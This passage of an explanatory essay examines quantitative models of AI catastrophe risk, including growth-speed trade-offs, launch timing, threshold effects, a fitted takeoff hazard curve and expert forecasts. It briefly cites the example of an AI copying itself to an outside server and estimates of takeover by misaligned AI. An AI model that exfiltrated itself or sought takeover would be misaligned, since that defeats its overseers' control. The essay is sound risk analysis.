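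This argument is valid but depends on an unlimited time period. In the example, a government that cares about the next 15 years should prefer the normal speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also concede that acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy when catastrophe is certain anyway. And the argument gives no reason to believe that a safe stage exists.

### How the speed of progress enters a step hazard

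To cover both kinds of danger, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate depend on speed as well:

h = d A^α v^ζ

Here d sets the overall scale, α sets how much more dangerous advanced technology is, and ζ sets how the hazard responds to speed. Dividing by v, as before, gives the hazard accumulated at each level of technology, which is proportional to v^(ζ−1). Doubling the speed therefore multiplies H by 2^(ζ−1). The table starts from an H of 0.4, which corresponds to a 33 percent chance of catastrophe.

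| ζ | H at double speed | Chance of catastrophe at double speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure state hazard) | 0.20 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 25% |
| 1 (fixed risk for each advance) | 0.40 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 0.57 | 43% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 55% |

When ζ is exactly 1, each new technology carries a fixed risk, like each trigger pull in Russian roulette. The total risk depends on how many technologies people develop, not how quickly they develop them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner read Jones's model this way. Stopping would still lower the total risk by preventing later experiments.

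For AI, one argument for a ζ above 1 is that researchers learn from each system before they build the next. If a developer trains three generations in the time it used to take to train one, it has less time to find a flaw in the first before the flaw carries over to the others. Nobody has measured ζ, and whether faster development raises or lowers overall risk depends on it.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), revised in December 2025, concludes that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. The business newsletter 2PM reproduces a passage of the revision's reasoning in *Strategy* (2026). If the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth raises the step hazard while lowering the state hazard, so a finite growth rate can minimise total risk. That rate is above zero as long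 as there is any state hazard.

Suppose that, at today's speed, crossing a range of technology adds 0.20 of state hazard and 0.05 of step hazard, and that ζ is 2 for the step hazard. Doubling the speed changes these to 0.10 and 0.10, so the total falls from 0.25 to 0.20. Doubling it again gives 0.05 and 0.20, which brings the total back to 0.25. The total is lowest at twice today's speed, so that is the best speed. If the two starting numbers are swapped, the best speed is half of today's. Saying that the best speed is positive is a weak conclusion, because almost any state hazard guarantees it. Whether the best speed is high depends on the ratio of state to step hazard, which nobody has estimated.

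2PM goes much further and tells executives that people outrun risk instead of waiting it out. The paper doesn't support that as general advice. In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the effect of acceleration on step hazard ambiguous and say their results are not an argument against regulating the use of risky technology.

### A power law with a safety policy

So far the hazard has depended only on technology. In their main model, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a policy choice, x, the share of possible consumption that society keeps. The rest goes on safety, either directly or through bans on profitable but risky activities. The hazard rate is then

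h = d A^α x^β

Consumption is A times x. The exponents α and β, unrelated to the ones in earlier equations, are elasticities. A 1 percent rise in technology raises the hazard by about α percent, and a 1 percent cut in x lowers it by about β percent. The authors assume that α is positive, because technology seems to have raised the hazard in the past, and that β is greater than both α and 1.

If β exceeds α, society can reduce the hazard as technology improves without cutting consumption. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 2, a doubling of technology doubles the hazard if people consume all the gains. If they instead keep consumption at its old level, x falls to one half, which divides the doubled hazard by four and leaves it at half its original level. If β were below α, the hazard would rise even if society spent every gain on safety, and only a collapse in consumption could prevent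 a catastrophe.

A planner now chooses x at each date to maximize wellbeing over time. Early on, people are poor, so extra consumption is valuable and the future is less worth protecting. The planner therefore spends nothing on safety, and the hazard grows exponentially at α times the growth rate of technology. Once people are rich enough, staying alive matters more to them than extra consumption, so x starts to fall and the hazard eventually falls too. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and a well-known version describes pollution. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2019), an earlier draft of the paper, found the same shape and suggested that humanity may be living in a "time of perils".

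Whether the fall is fast enough for permanent survival depends on γ, the number that sets how quickly extra consumption loses value. When γ is above 1, the hazard ends up falling exponentially, at a rate of

(β − α)(γ − 1)g / (β + γ − 1)

where g is the growth rate of technology. When γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls like 1/t, which is too slow. Below 1 it settles at a positive constant, and catastrophe is again certain.

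In the paper's simulation, technology grows by 2 percent a year and γ is 1.5. The hazard rises by 2 percent a year for about 25 years, and in the long run it falls by only 0.4 percent a year. The chance of permanent survival is about 65 percent. The values for growth, γ and the discount rate come from economic research, and today's hazard is set at about 0.1 percent a year to match an often-cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. The date of the turning point was chosen to make the illustration clear, so the 65 percent is an example and not a forecast.

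The simulation also suggests that the gain from speed is small. A ten-year jump in technology raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, and only if safety policy jumps forward too.

Policy also changes the result for step hazard. Without it, a brief acceleration lowers total risk only if ζ is below 1. Once the planner has started spending on safety, the limit on ζ rises to 1 + β/(γ − 1), because faster progress makes each unit of safety spending more worthwhile. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that this exaggerates the effect for many technologies, because in the model one safety effort protects against every experiment under way at the time. That is true of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, but not of safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy.

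### When acceleration makes survival impossible

The favourable results require safety to keep up with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which it doesn't. They set the hazard rate to A times x, where x falls on a fixed schedule, as 1/(1 + t)². This x could represent laws and protective tools that improve over time at a pace that doesn't depend on how fast technology advances.

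If technology grows as (1 + t)^k, the hazard rate is (1 + t)^(k−2). For k below 1, the cumulative hazard H is 1/(1 − k). With k at 0.5, H is 2 and the chance of permanent survival is about 14 percent. With k at 1.5, the hazard falls too slowly for H to stay finite, so the chance of permanent survival is zero. Safety measures improve on the same schedule in both cases, so the difference is due entirely to faster technological growth.

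Which case is closer to AI depends on what sets the pace of safety work. If AI systems do most of the safety research, faster AI could speed up safety too. Legislation, treaties and the training of inspectors take human time, so the fixed schedule looks more realistic for them. The optimal planner is also a generous assumption, which the paper lists as one of its main limitations.

Critics of the 2019 draft raised a more basic objection to the power law. The main conclusions depend on fixed elasticities, and there is little evidence that the real ones stay fixed. If safety technology is weak today but becomes powerful later, someone who measured the elasticities now would wrongly conclude that catastrophe was certain. Society could also choose safer ways of producing the same goods, which would change α. The actual path of risk may depend mostly on which technologies arrive first, and a single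 index for all technology can't represent that order.

Despite these objections, a few ordinary assumptions about wealth can still produce a period of high danger followed by a safer one, because it makes sense for people to spend more on staying alive as they get richer. The claims about when risk peaks and how much acceleration helps are much more fragile.

### A launch risk that falls with waiting

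Some modellers put all of AI's danger into one event, the launch of a superintelligent system, which gives a step hazard concentrated on a single date. In a second model, Jones calculates the largest one-off risk that would be worth taking. With γ at 2 and an AI that raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, that risk is 4.9 percent. If the AI also halved the death rate, it would be 29 percent, because longer lives directly offset the chance of dying. Jones treats the launch as a choice between now and never, so the model does not allow waiting for a lower risk.

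To include waiting, let p(t) be the probability that a launch at time t ends in catastrophe, and let m be a constant background hazard from everything else. The chance of surviving until t and then launching safely is

e^(−mt) × (1 − p(t))

Waiting improves this as long as the annual percentage increase in the chance of a safe launch, 1 − p, exceeds the background hazard, m. It isn't enough for the annual percentage fall in p to exceed m. If p is 0.5 percent and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year raises the chance of a safe launch by only 0.05 percentage points, so waiting isn't worthwhile if the background hazard is 0.1 percent.

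If the launch risk p falls exponentially at a rate r and the background hazard is m, the best time to launch is when p reaches m/(m + r). With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year and a launch risk that falls by 10 percent a year, this threshold is just under 1 percent. A government that saw a 1 percent annual chance of its own destruction would launch when the risk was still about 9 percent. The most threatened actor therefore has a reason to launch first, at a risk too high for everyone else.

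Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, cites a minimal model of this kind from 2021 and then develops a different one, based only on the interests of people alive today. The background hazard in this model is ordinary death, which Bostrom sets at 1/40 a year, for a remaining life expectancy of 40 years. He assumes that a successful launch would lower it to 1/1,400, roughly the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. With these numbers, launching immediately is better than never launching unless the risk from launching is above 97 percent.

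When waiting is possible, the launch date that gives people the most expected years of life is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the launch risk today, m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after a successful launch, and r is again the rate at which the launch risk falls. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best date is now. The table shows the best waits that this formula gives.

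| Fall in launch risk per year | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | 14 years |
| 5% | launch now | 8.8 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 14 years |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In every column the wait is longest when the rate of progress is moderate. If a risk that is 50 percent today falls by 1 percent a year, a year's delay lowers it by half a percentage point, while about 2.5 percent of the people waiting die. If it falls by 90 percent a year, it reaches 5 percent after one year and 1 percent after 20 months, so further delay soon gains little. Bostrom also concludes that very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. However, the risk at launch is about 1 percent after fast progress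 and still 50 percent with slow progress.

Bostrom doubts that safety research would progress steadily. In a further version of the model, it speeds up sharply for some weeks or months once a system is ready to deploy, because researchers can then test the system itself, and slows down as they run out of easier problems. This pattern usually favours moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing for anywhere from months to a few years. Bostrom also models a developer who tests repeatedly and decides after each result whether to deploy, which works better than fixing a date in advance.

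The waits are short largely because the formula counts the deaths of people alive now and leaves out future generations. For a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, it gives a wait of 9.4 years. If only threats to humanity's survival count, and they amount to 0.1 percent a year, the earlier rule gives about 38 years. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves the interests of future generations to later work. The waits also depend on the form of p(t). An exponential decline assumes that research can eventually remove nearly all of the risk. If some of the risk were irreducible, long waits would reduce it by less.

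### Does exponential technology mean double-exponential risk?

Others expect the hazard to rise far more steeply than technology does. In an unfinished 2018 draft, Shovelain and Turchin argue that exponential progress leads to at least double-exponential growth in the probability of catastrophe, where the exponent itself grows exponentially. They expect most of the danger to fall within a single "dangerous decade", which could start as early as the 2020s.

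Shovelain and Turchin begin with n people or groups who have access to a dangerous technology, each with a small chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of surviving T years is (1 − p)^(nT). As the technology gets cheaper, n grows exponentially. n may grow faster than prices fall, because there are many more people of modest means than rich ones. They estimate that halving the price of a device triples the number of Americans who can afford it.

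The draft's formula for a growing n contains a mistake: it multiplies the number of years elapsed by the current number of groups, as if all of today's groups had been active from the start. The correct exponent adds up the number of groups year by year. The table compares the two using the draft's values, a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 for each group and e^(0.5t) groups after t years.

| Years elapsed | Chance of catastrophe, draft's formula | Chance of catastrophe, groups added up over time |
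|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| 14 | 14% | 2.2% |
| 18 | 77% | 15% |
| 22 | nearly 100% | 70% |
| 24 | nearly 100% | 96% |

With the correct sum, the hazard rate is p times n, so it grows exponentially. The cumulative hazard, H, soon grows almost exponentially too, as does the probability of catastrophe while that probability is small. Only the chance of survival, e^(−H), changes double-exponentially.

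The idea of a dangerous decade still roughly holds after the correction. With an exponentially growing hazard, the probability of catastrophe rises from 5 to 95 percent in about 5.9 doublings, whatever the starting risk. Shovelain and Turchin assume a doubling time of about two years, so this takes just under 12 years (though the e^(0.5t) in their calculation doubles every 1.4 years). They are also right that the starting risk matters surprisingly little. Making each group ten times safer delays the curve by only 3.3 doublings, or under seven years.

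If the technology also gets more dangerous and p grows exponentially, the risk still grows exponentially, but with a shorter doubling time, because the product of two exponentials is another exponential. Shovelain and Turchin get a double exponential only by assuming that p itself grows double-exponentially. In their example, p, the yearly probability for each group, passes 100 percent within three years, and a commenter on the draft asks whether the formula should prevent this.

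Exponential growth in technology doesn't determine how the hazard grows. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a model in which the hazard rate rises linearly with the logarithm of consumption, so exponential growth in consumption adds the same amount to the hazard each year. The next table compares three rules for the hazard, all with technology doubling every two years and a starting hazard of 0.1 percent a year.

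| Hazard rate | Path over time | After 10 years | After 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% × (1 + ln A) | straight line | 0.45% a year | 0.59% a year |
| 0.1% × A | exponential | 3.2% a year | 12.8% a year |
| 0.1% × e^(0.1(A − 1)) | double exponential | 2.2% a year | 328 a year |

After ten years the double exponential is still below the plain exponential. Four years later its hazard rate is 328 a year, so a catastrophe would be expected in about a day. A modeller needs a specific reason to believe in a double exponential, such as a mechanism by which each equal addition to capability multiplies the danger. Shovelain and Turchin don't provide one for AI, but they do describe a process that would flatten the curve, in which smaller disasters halt technological progress before the largest ones become possible.

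### Thresholds

A hazard can also stay close to zero until capability reaches a critical level and then jump. For example, the risk that an AI copies itself to an outside server and keeps running there could plausibly stay low while the AI falls just short of being able to do it, then rise sharply once it can do it reliably.

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, describes such jumps with catastrophe theory, the mathematics of systems that change suddenly when a condition changes slightly. A standard example is a ball resting in a hollow. As the surface slowly tilts, the hollow gets shallower and the ball barely moves, until the hollow disappears and the ball rolls far away. In Perrier's model, the tilt is a control parameter a with a critical value a_c. Below a_c, the AI system stays in a safe state and the damage is zero. Above a_c, the safe state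 no longer exists, so the system moves to another state, and the damage depends on how far that state is from the safe one.

Perrier's main claim is that, near the threshold, the probability of extreme damage is effectively the probability that a exceeds a_c. If so, a regulator could control the worst outcomes by keeping a well below a_c. To prove the claim, Perrier assumes that damage becomes infinite as a approaches a_c from above.

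The paper's own example doesn't satisfy that assumption. It uses a fold, the simplest kind of sudden change in the theory, and gives a new state whose distance from the safe one grows with the square root of a − a_c. That distance is zero at the threshold, so the damage starts small and grows smoothly. Extreme damage requires a to go far beyond a_c, and its probability depends on how widely a can vary. Perrier concludes that the damage has a heavy tail, meaning that rare, enormous losses make up much of the total. In this example the tail is heavy only if the distribution of a already has a heavy tail, which a bell curve does not.

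A system can have a real threshold without following Perrier's equations, so this doesn't count against threshold models in general. They are hard to apply, though, because nobody knows what to measure. Perrier suggests computing power, how much a system acts on its own, or the intensity of attacks on it, and says the choice is still open. Nobody knows the critical value of any of these.

A modeller can still use a threshold whose position is unknown. Suppose crossing it causes a catastrophe at once, and it is equally likely to lie in any of the next ten doublings of capability. The first doubling carries a 10 percent risk. If the first five pass safely, the threshold must lie in one of the other five, so the sixth carries a 20 percent risk. The risk depends on the number of doublings, not on how long they take, so this is a step hazard with a ζ of 1. If crossing the threshold only starts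 a period of high hazard, the time spent above it also matters.

A power law with a large exponent behaves almost like a threshold. If the hazard rate is proportional to A^20, then when capability A is at half the critical level, the hazard is about one millionth of what it will be at that level, far too low to detect from accidents. If A doubles every four months, the hazard would rise a millionfold in that time.

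## Setting a hazard curve from expert judgement

Modellers have to rely on people's judgements to put numbers into a power law or any other form for the hazard. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (November 2026) gives enough detail about how it does this for a reader to redo the main steps with a calculator. The model covers what the AI Futures Project calls the takeoff period, from fully automated software engineering to AI that outclasses top human experts.

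### The hazard equation

In the model, the hazard rate λ at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) dF/dt] e^(−S)

The capability index, F, rises from 0 to 1 over the takeoff period at a pace of dF/dt. The state hazard, h(F), is a monthly rate. The step hazard, k(F), is measured per unit of capability gained, and multiplying it by dF/dt gives a monthly rate.

S is a stock of safety knowledge, measured by how much it reduces the hazard. Adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to S halves the hazard. S grows by σ, the safety yield, each month as long as the lab uses its usual 5 percent of computing power for safety research. Using all its computing power for safety research would make S grow only 2.7 times as fast, because Gan assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power used for safety.

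The factor e^(−S) reduces both kinds of hazard in the same proportion, and knowledge gained early fully protects every later model. Both assumptions are simplifications. For instance, better monitoring of deployed models might do little to make the next training run safer.

### Three judgements offered as an example

Three estimates set the curve. At full speed, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The group's proposed "safety-case regime", a monthly cap on each company's risk, would cut that chance to about 40 percent.

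All three come from one passage in the AI Futures Project's proposals for slowing AI development. The group says it is highly uncertain about how fast takeoff would be and how hard AI is to align. It offers the numbers "for the sake of example" and attributes them to imaginary risk assessors. It had spent less than a week on the proposals and hoped to have a better-tested version within months. Its wider forecasts also allow for a much slower takeoff. According to Gan, the group's published medians for this stretch range from 9 to 18 months, but the 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

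Three judgements are not enough to draw the curve, so Gan adds assumptions about its shape and about the pace of research.

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Length of takeoff at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's example |
| Catastrophe probability at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's example |
| Catastrophe probability under the regime | 40% | AI Futures Project's example |
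| How hazard rises with capability | exponentially | assumed |
| Share of the danger in the second half of the capability range | three quarters | assumed |
| Share of the danger that is state hazard | one half | assumed |
| Research speed at the end, compared with the start, for the same computing power | 10 times | assumed |
| Doubling time of computing power | 6 months | assumed, close to the past trend |
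| Exponent κ | 2 ln 3, about 2.2 | follows from the three-quarters share |
| Hazard scale b | 0.381 | fitted to the 75% |
| Safety yield σ | 0.086 a month | fitted to the 40% |

### From the judgements to a curve

The curve begins as a hazard per unit of capability. Gan assumes that at full speed this equals b e^(κF), where b sets the scale and κ the steepness. Adding it up from F = 0 to F = 1 gives the cumulative hazard:

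H = b(e^κ − 1)/κ

The part that falls in the second half of the capability range is

(e^κ − e^(κ/2))/(e^κ − 1) = e^(κ/2)/(e^(κ/2) + 1)

This equals three quarters when e^(κ/2) = 3, so κ = 2 ln 3. The hazard per unit of capability is then nine times as high at the end as at the start.

The 75 percent probability fixes the scale, b. It corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or 1.386. Since e^κ is 9, (e^κ − 1)/κ is 3.64, so b = 1.386/3.64 = 0.381.

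To get a monthly rate, the modeller multiplies by the pace of progress, which rises 28-fold over the 18 months. A factor of 10 comes from AI speeding up research. The remaining factor of 2.8 comes from an eightfold increase in computing power, because research speed grows with the square root of computing power. The monthly hazard rises about 255-fold (9 × 28), from 0.0047 to 1.20. More of that rise comes from the assumed growth curve for capability than from the assumption that more capable models are more dangerous.

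Capability passes the halfway mark only after 15.1 months. The chance of catastrophe up to then is 29 percent. If none has occurred by that point, the chance in the remaining three months is 65 percent.

Gan splits the hazard evenly between state and step hazard at every moment of the full-speed path. Step hazard per month rises with the pace of capability growth, so state hazard has to rise with it. In the fitted model, the monthly danger of running a system therefore depends on how quickly the lab would have passed that level of capability at full speed, and there is no obvious reason why it should. The two hazards could instead be equal only in total, which would allow a much flatter state hazard.

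The safety yield comes from the 40 percent. Gan represents the regime as a 12-month pause at the very start, during which safety research continues at its usual share. The lab then follows the full-speed path with an extra 12σ of knowledge, which multiplies the hazard of that path by e^(−12σ). The initial model also adds a little hazard while everyone waits. A 40 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.511, so σ has to solve

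h(0)(1 − e^(−12σ))/σ + 1.386 e^(−12σ) = 0.511

Here h(0), the state hazard of the initial model, is 0.00235 a month, and the solution is σ = 0.086. Waiting contributes 0.018 to the total and the later path 0.493. Since e^(−0.086) is about 0.917, each month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

### Treating a safety regime as a pause

The 8.3 percent depends on treating the regime as a year of waiting, which Gan labels a modelling assumption. The regime the AI Futures Project describes would instead push companies to use safer but less efficient designs, spend more on monitoring, and withdraw a model they catch misbehaving. None of these measures has to take a year, and some would reduce danger without any new research. The group also wants most of the extra time to come late in takeoff, when the risk is higher and AI systems can help with safety work, whereas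 Gan's pause puts all of it at the beginning.

Even the 12-month figure comes from a separate estimate of how long China would need to catch up. In its example, the group says only that the regime could reach 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead.

Solving the same equation under other readings gives very different yields:

| Reading of the regime | Later hazard removed per month of research |
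|---|---|
| 12-month pause at the start, 40% risk (Gan) | 8.3% |
| Same pause, 50% risk | 5.8% |
| Same pause, 30% risk | 11.0% |
| 6-month pause at the start, 40% risk | 15.6% |
| 24-month pause at the start, 40% risk | 4.4% |
| 12-month pause at the start, with monitoring and safer designs providing half of the fall in hazard | 3.3% |
| 12-month pause halfway through the capability range, 40% risk | 30% |

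The last figure is so high because a late pause protects against only the hazard that remains, and because the model on hold is already dangerous. These readings all fit what the AI Futures Project wrote, and they yield figures from 3.3 to 30 percent.

For the fit, Gan also assumes that computing power stops growing during the pause, although it keeps growing in the rest of the model. If it kept growing during the pause, the lab would catch up afterwards and finish only 5.2 months late, spending less time at each dangerous level than in the fit.

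A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), treats the 75 percent as the upper end of a range and adds a lower case of 25 percent. In the lower case, the regime cuts the probability to 10 percent, a figure chosen so that cumulative hazard falls in the same proportion as in the 75 percent case. The yield therefore stays at 8.3 percent. Halving or doubling the overall risk does not test the yield, because the yield depends on the proportion by which the regime reduces hazard.

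### Why one or two probabilities cannot fix a curve

A single probability fixes only the area under the hazard curve. The next table keeps the 75 percent and Gan's pace of progress but varies the share of the danger that falls in the second half of the capability range.

| Share in the second half | Monthly hazard at the start | Monthly hazard at the end | Chance of catastrophe in the first 15.1 months | Chance over 18 months |
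|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.017 | 0.48 | 50% | 75% |
| 60% | 0.011 | 0.71 | 43% | 75% |
| 75% (Gan) | 0.0047 | 1.20 | 29% | 75% |
| 90% | 0.0009 | 2.15 | 13% | 75% |

A government deciding whether to act in the first year would want to know which row it is in. Neither the 75 percent nor the 40 percent probability can determine this. The 40 percent describes a different policy, and the fit already uses it to set the safety yield. The model has four unknowns (scale, steepness, state share and yield) but only two probabilities to fit, so Gan has to assume two of the unknowns. Matching both probabilities exactly is therefore no evidence that the assumed values are correct.

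One more question would replace an assumption with a judgement. If experts gave the chance of catastrophe before the halfway mark, the share of danger in the second half would follow directly:

share = 1 − ln(1 − P_half)/ln(1 − P_full)

If an expert gives a probability of 75 percent for the whole period, an answer of 13 percent for the first half implies that 90 percent of the cumulative hazard falls in the second half. An answer of 43 percent implies that 60 percent does. An exponential can fit any two such points, so a probability for a third point would test whether the exponential form is suitable.

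To separate state hazard from step hazard, experts would have to consider a different speed of progress, because the two rise together on a single path, however many dates are added. If the same progress took 36 months instead of 18, with no more safety knowledge at any level of capability, state hazard would double and step hazard would stay the same. The chance of catastrophe would remain 75 percent if all the danger were step hazard, rise to 87.5 percent if half were state hazard, and reach 94 percent if all of it were. Nobody seems to have asked a panel this question, though it would be easy to do.

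### Recent expert and superforecaster estimates

Other estimates of AI catastrophe are mostly far below 75 percent, but few of them describe the same event.

In 2023, Grace and colleagues put several differently worded questions to 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers to one of them, which asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median of 1,321 answers was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, so using the mean instead of the median more than triples the cumulative hazard. The question set no deadline, so a modeller has to assume a period to convert the answers into a monthly rate.

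Estimates also depend heavily on who answers. When the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered an adapted version of the same question before the talks, the mean was 50.5 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to self-selection, and also to changes in the wording and the two years of progress in between.

The most useful recent figures for a modeller come from a standing panel described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Its 339 experts answer forecasting questions in repeated waves, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. In the wave of 19 May to 10 June 2026, respondents estimated the chance that AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of the world's population within a five-year period. They gave separate estimates for slow AI progress up to 2030,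 in which AI is a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert forecasts from that wave. The table shows them alongside answers about the same kind of event from the institute's 2022 tournament.

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
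|---|---|---|---|
| Panel experts, slow progress (2026) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Panel experts, rapid progress (2026) | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Tournament AI experts, 30 people (2022) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 88 people (2022) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The median is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times as high for 2030. The survey is one of the few attempts to measure how expert judgements of risk vary with capability, and its results support making the hazard rise with capability. They don't give the slope of a hazard curve, because the factor of five compares total risk in two whole futures. Respondents may also have assumed that a world with rapid progress differs in other ways, such as having weaker regulation. The ratio of two medians need not match the ratio that a typical expert would give.

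Averaging the two sets of forecasts into one overall probability requires the chance of each scenario, which the panel has not supplied. In an earlier wave, experts forecast what share of panel members would later say that each scenario matched reality best. Their forecasts averaged 28 percent for the slow scenario and 23 percent for the rapid one. These shares are not probabilities of the scenarios, because someone who expects exactly 23 percent of the panel to pick the rapid scenario, and most to pick another, may think it very unlikely to be the best match. A commenter on the forum post *Introducing LEAP* (2025) raised this problem, and the institute corrected the wording of its report.

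Looser definitions of catastrophe produce much higher estimates. The MIT survey of 272 experts from late 2025 set the threshold at only a million deaths and also counted civilisation-scale harm to institutions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean probability of 21.5 percent over five years for dangerous AI capabilities alone. The paper describes the figures as expert belief, which is sensible because they are hard to combine into a credible total. Even with safety measures, the experts gave each of 24 categories more than a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. If the categories were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be over 70 percent. The categories overlap, which lowers the total, but the experts probably didn't have a particular total in mind.

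There are fewer estimates for takeover, the event in Gan's model. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which in 2022 put the probability of takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, gives takeover risks from 7 percent with the strongest safety effort to 75 percent with almost none. The top figure equals the AI Futures Project's, and Greenblatt's estimates alone vary as widely as most of the estimates from different groups. A modeller who uses one of these probabilities therefore also has to adopt its assumptions about safety effort. It is unclear whether any of these forecasters had in mind Gan's full-speed path, in which 5 percent of computing power goes to safety.

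A median also hides the disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues found that these each account for roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts. Experts' answers can also shift quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date surveyed AI researchers gave for AI that can do all tasks better than humans moved from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 a year later. It adds that framing a question differently can substantially change the answers.

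### What forecasts for several dates imply

The panel and the tournament covered three dates, so their medians imply a rough hazard curve. Each probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard, and the difference between neighbouring dates, divided by the years between them, gives the average annual hazard. For example, the experts' 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100 correspond to cumulative hazards of 0.051 and 0.105. The difference of 0.054 over 50 years is about 0.11 percent a year.

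| Forecasters | Hazard per year to 2030 | 2031 to 2050 | 2051 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel experts, slow progress | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Panel experts, rapid progress | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Tournament AI experts | 0.04% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.04% | 0.03% |

In every row the hazard is lower after 2050 than in the two decades before, and in the rapid scenario it is flat before then. None of the rows looks like a hazard that keeps growing exponentially. The forecasts for a smaller event show a similar pattern. In the 2026 wave, the median expert put the chance of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage at 62 percent by 2050. If it happened, the median expert put the chance that it would come by 2031 at 25 percent, and by 2035 at 50 percent. Combining these answers gives a hazard of about 3 percent a year to 2031,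 5 percent a year to 2035 and 4 percent a year after that.

This is only weak evidence against a curve like Gan's. The dates are so far apart that an 18-month surge in danger could fit inside any one of the intervals without showing. A forecast also averages over possible worlds, so its implied hazard can fall even if the hazard doesn't fall in any of them. Suppose someone gives a 10 percent chance to a world in which the hazard doubles every year until catastrophe is almost certain by 2040, and a 90 percent chance to a world with no danger. This person's implied hazard rises at first but is close to zero after 2040, because if no catastrophe has happened by then, the world is almost surely the safe one.

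Forecasts for more points in time would therefore help most if they described a single scenario and marked time by capability milestones instead of calendar years. A panel could estimate the chance of catastrophe between the automation of software engineering and each of three or four later milestones, given a stated speed of progress and level of safety effort. Those estimates would be direct evidence about the exponent that Gan had to assume.

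The answers would still need to be precise, especially at low probabilities, where an expert who writes 1 percent instead of 0.5 percent doubles the hazard. Rounding matters less at higher probabilities. If the true chances of catastrophe were 29 percent for the first half of takeoff and 75 percent for the whole, and a panel rounded them to 30 and 80, the second half's implied share of the total hazard would rise from 75 to 78 percent, which is a tolerable error.

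### Forecasters' record on rare events

The best available test of such judgements is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. The answers to the first 38 questions showed that participants had badly underestimated AI progress and that their accuracy did not correlate with their views on long-term risk. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* also reports that individual experts and superforecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. This result matters for rare events, although both groups clearly beat educated members of the public.

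The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which then did not happen. For such events, a forecast of "no change" scores very well until the event occurs, when it fails completely. Good scores on questions where nothing happened are therefore little evidence that a forecaster can tell a 1 percent risk from a 0.1 percent one, and they do not justify setting the risk of catastrophe to zero.

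If none of a few dozen rare events happens, that is only weak evidence for a forecaster who gave them a 0.1 percent chance over one who gave them 1 percent. Suppose the two forecasters gave these probabilities to each of 38 independent events. The chance that none would happen was 68 percent if the 1 percent forecast was right and 96 percent if the 0.1 percent forecast was right, so the outcome favours the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.4. It would take about 250 such questions without a single event to favour it by a factor of ten.

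The median of the tournament's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual forecaster. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend. Its advantage over individuals is a reason to prefer a panel's median to one group's worked example, although a median cannot correct an error that most of the panel shares.

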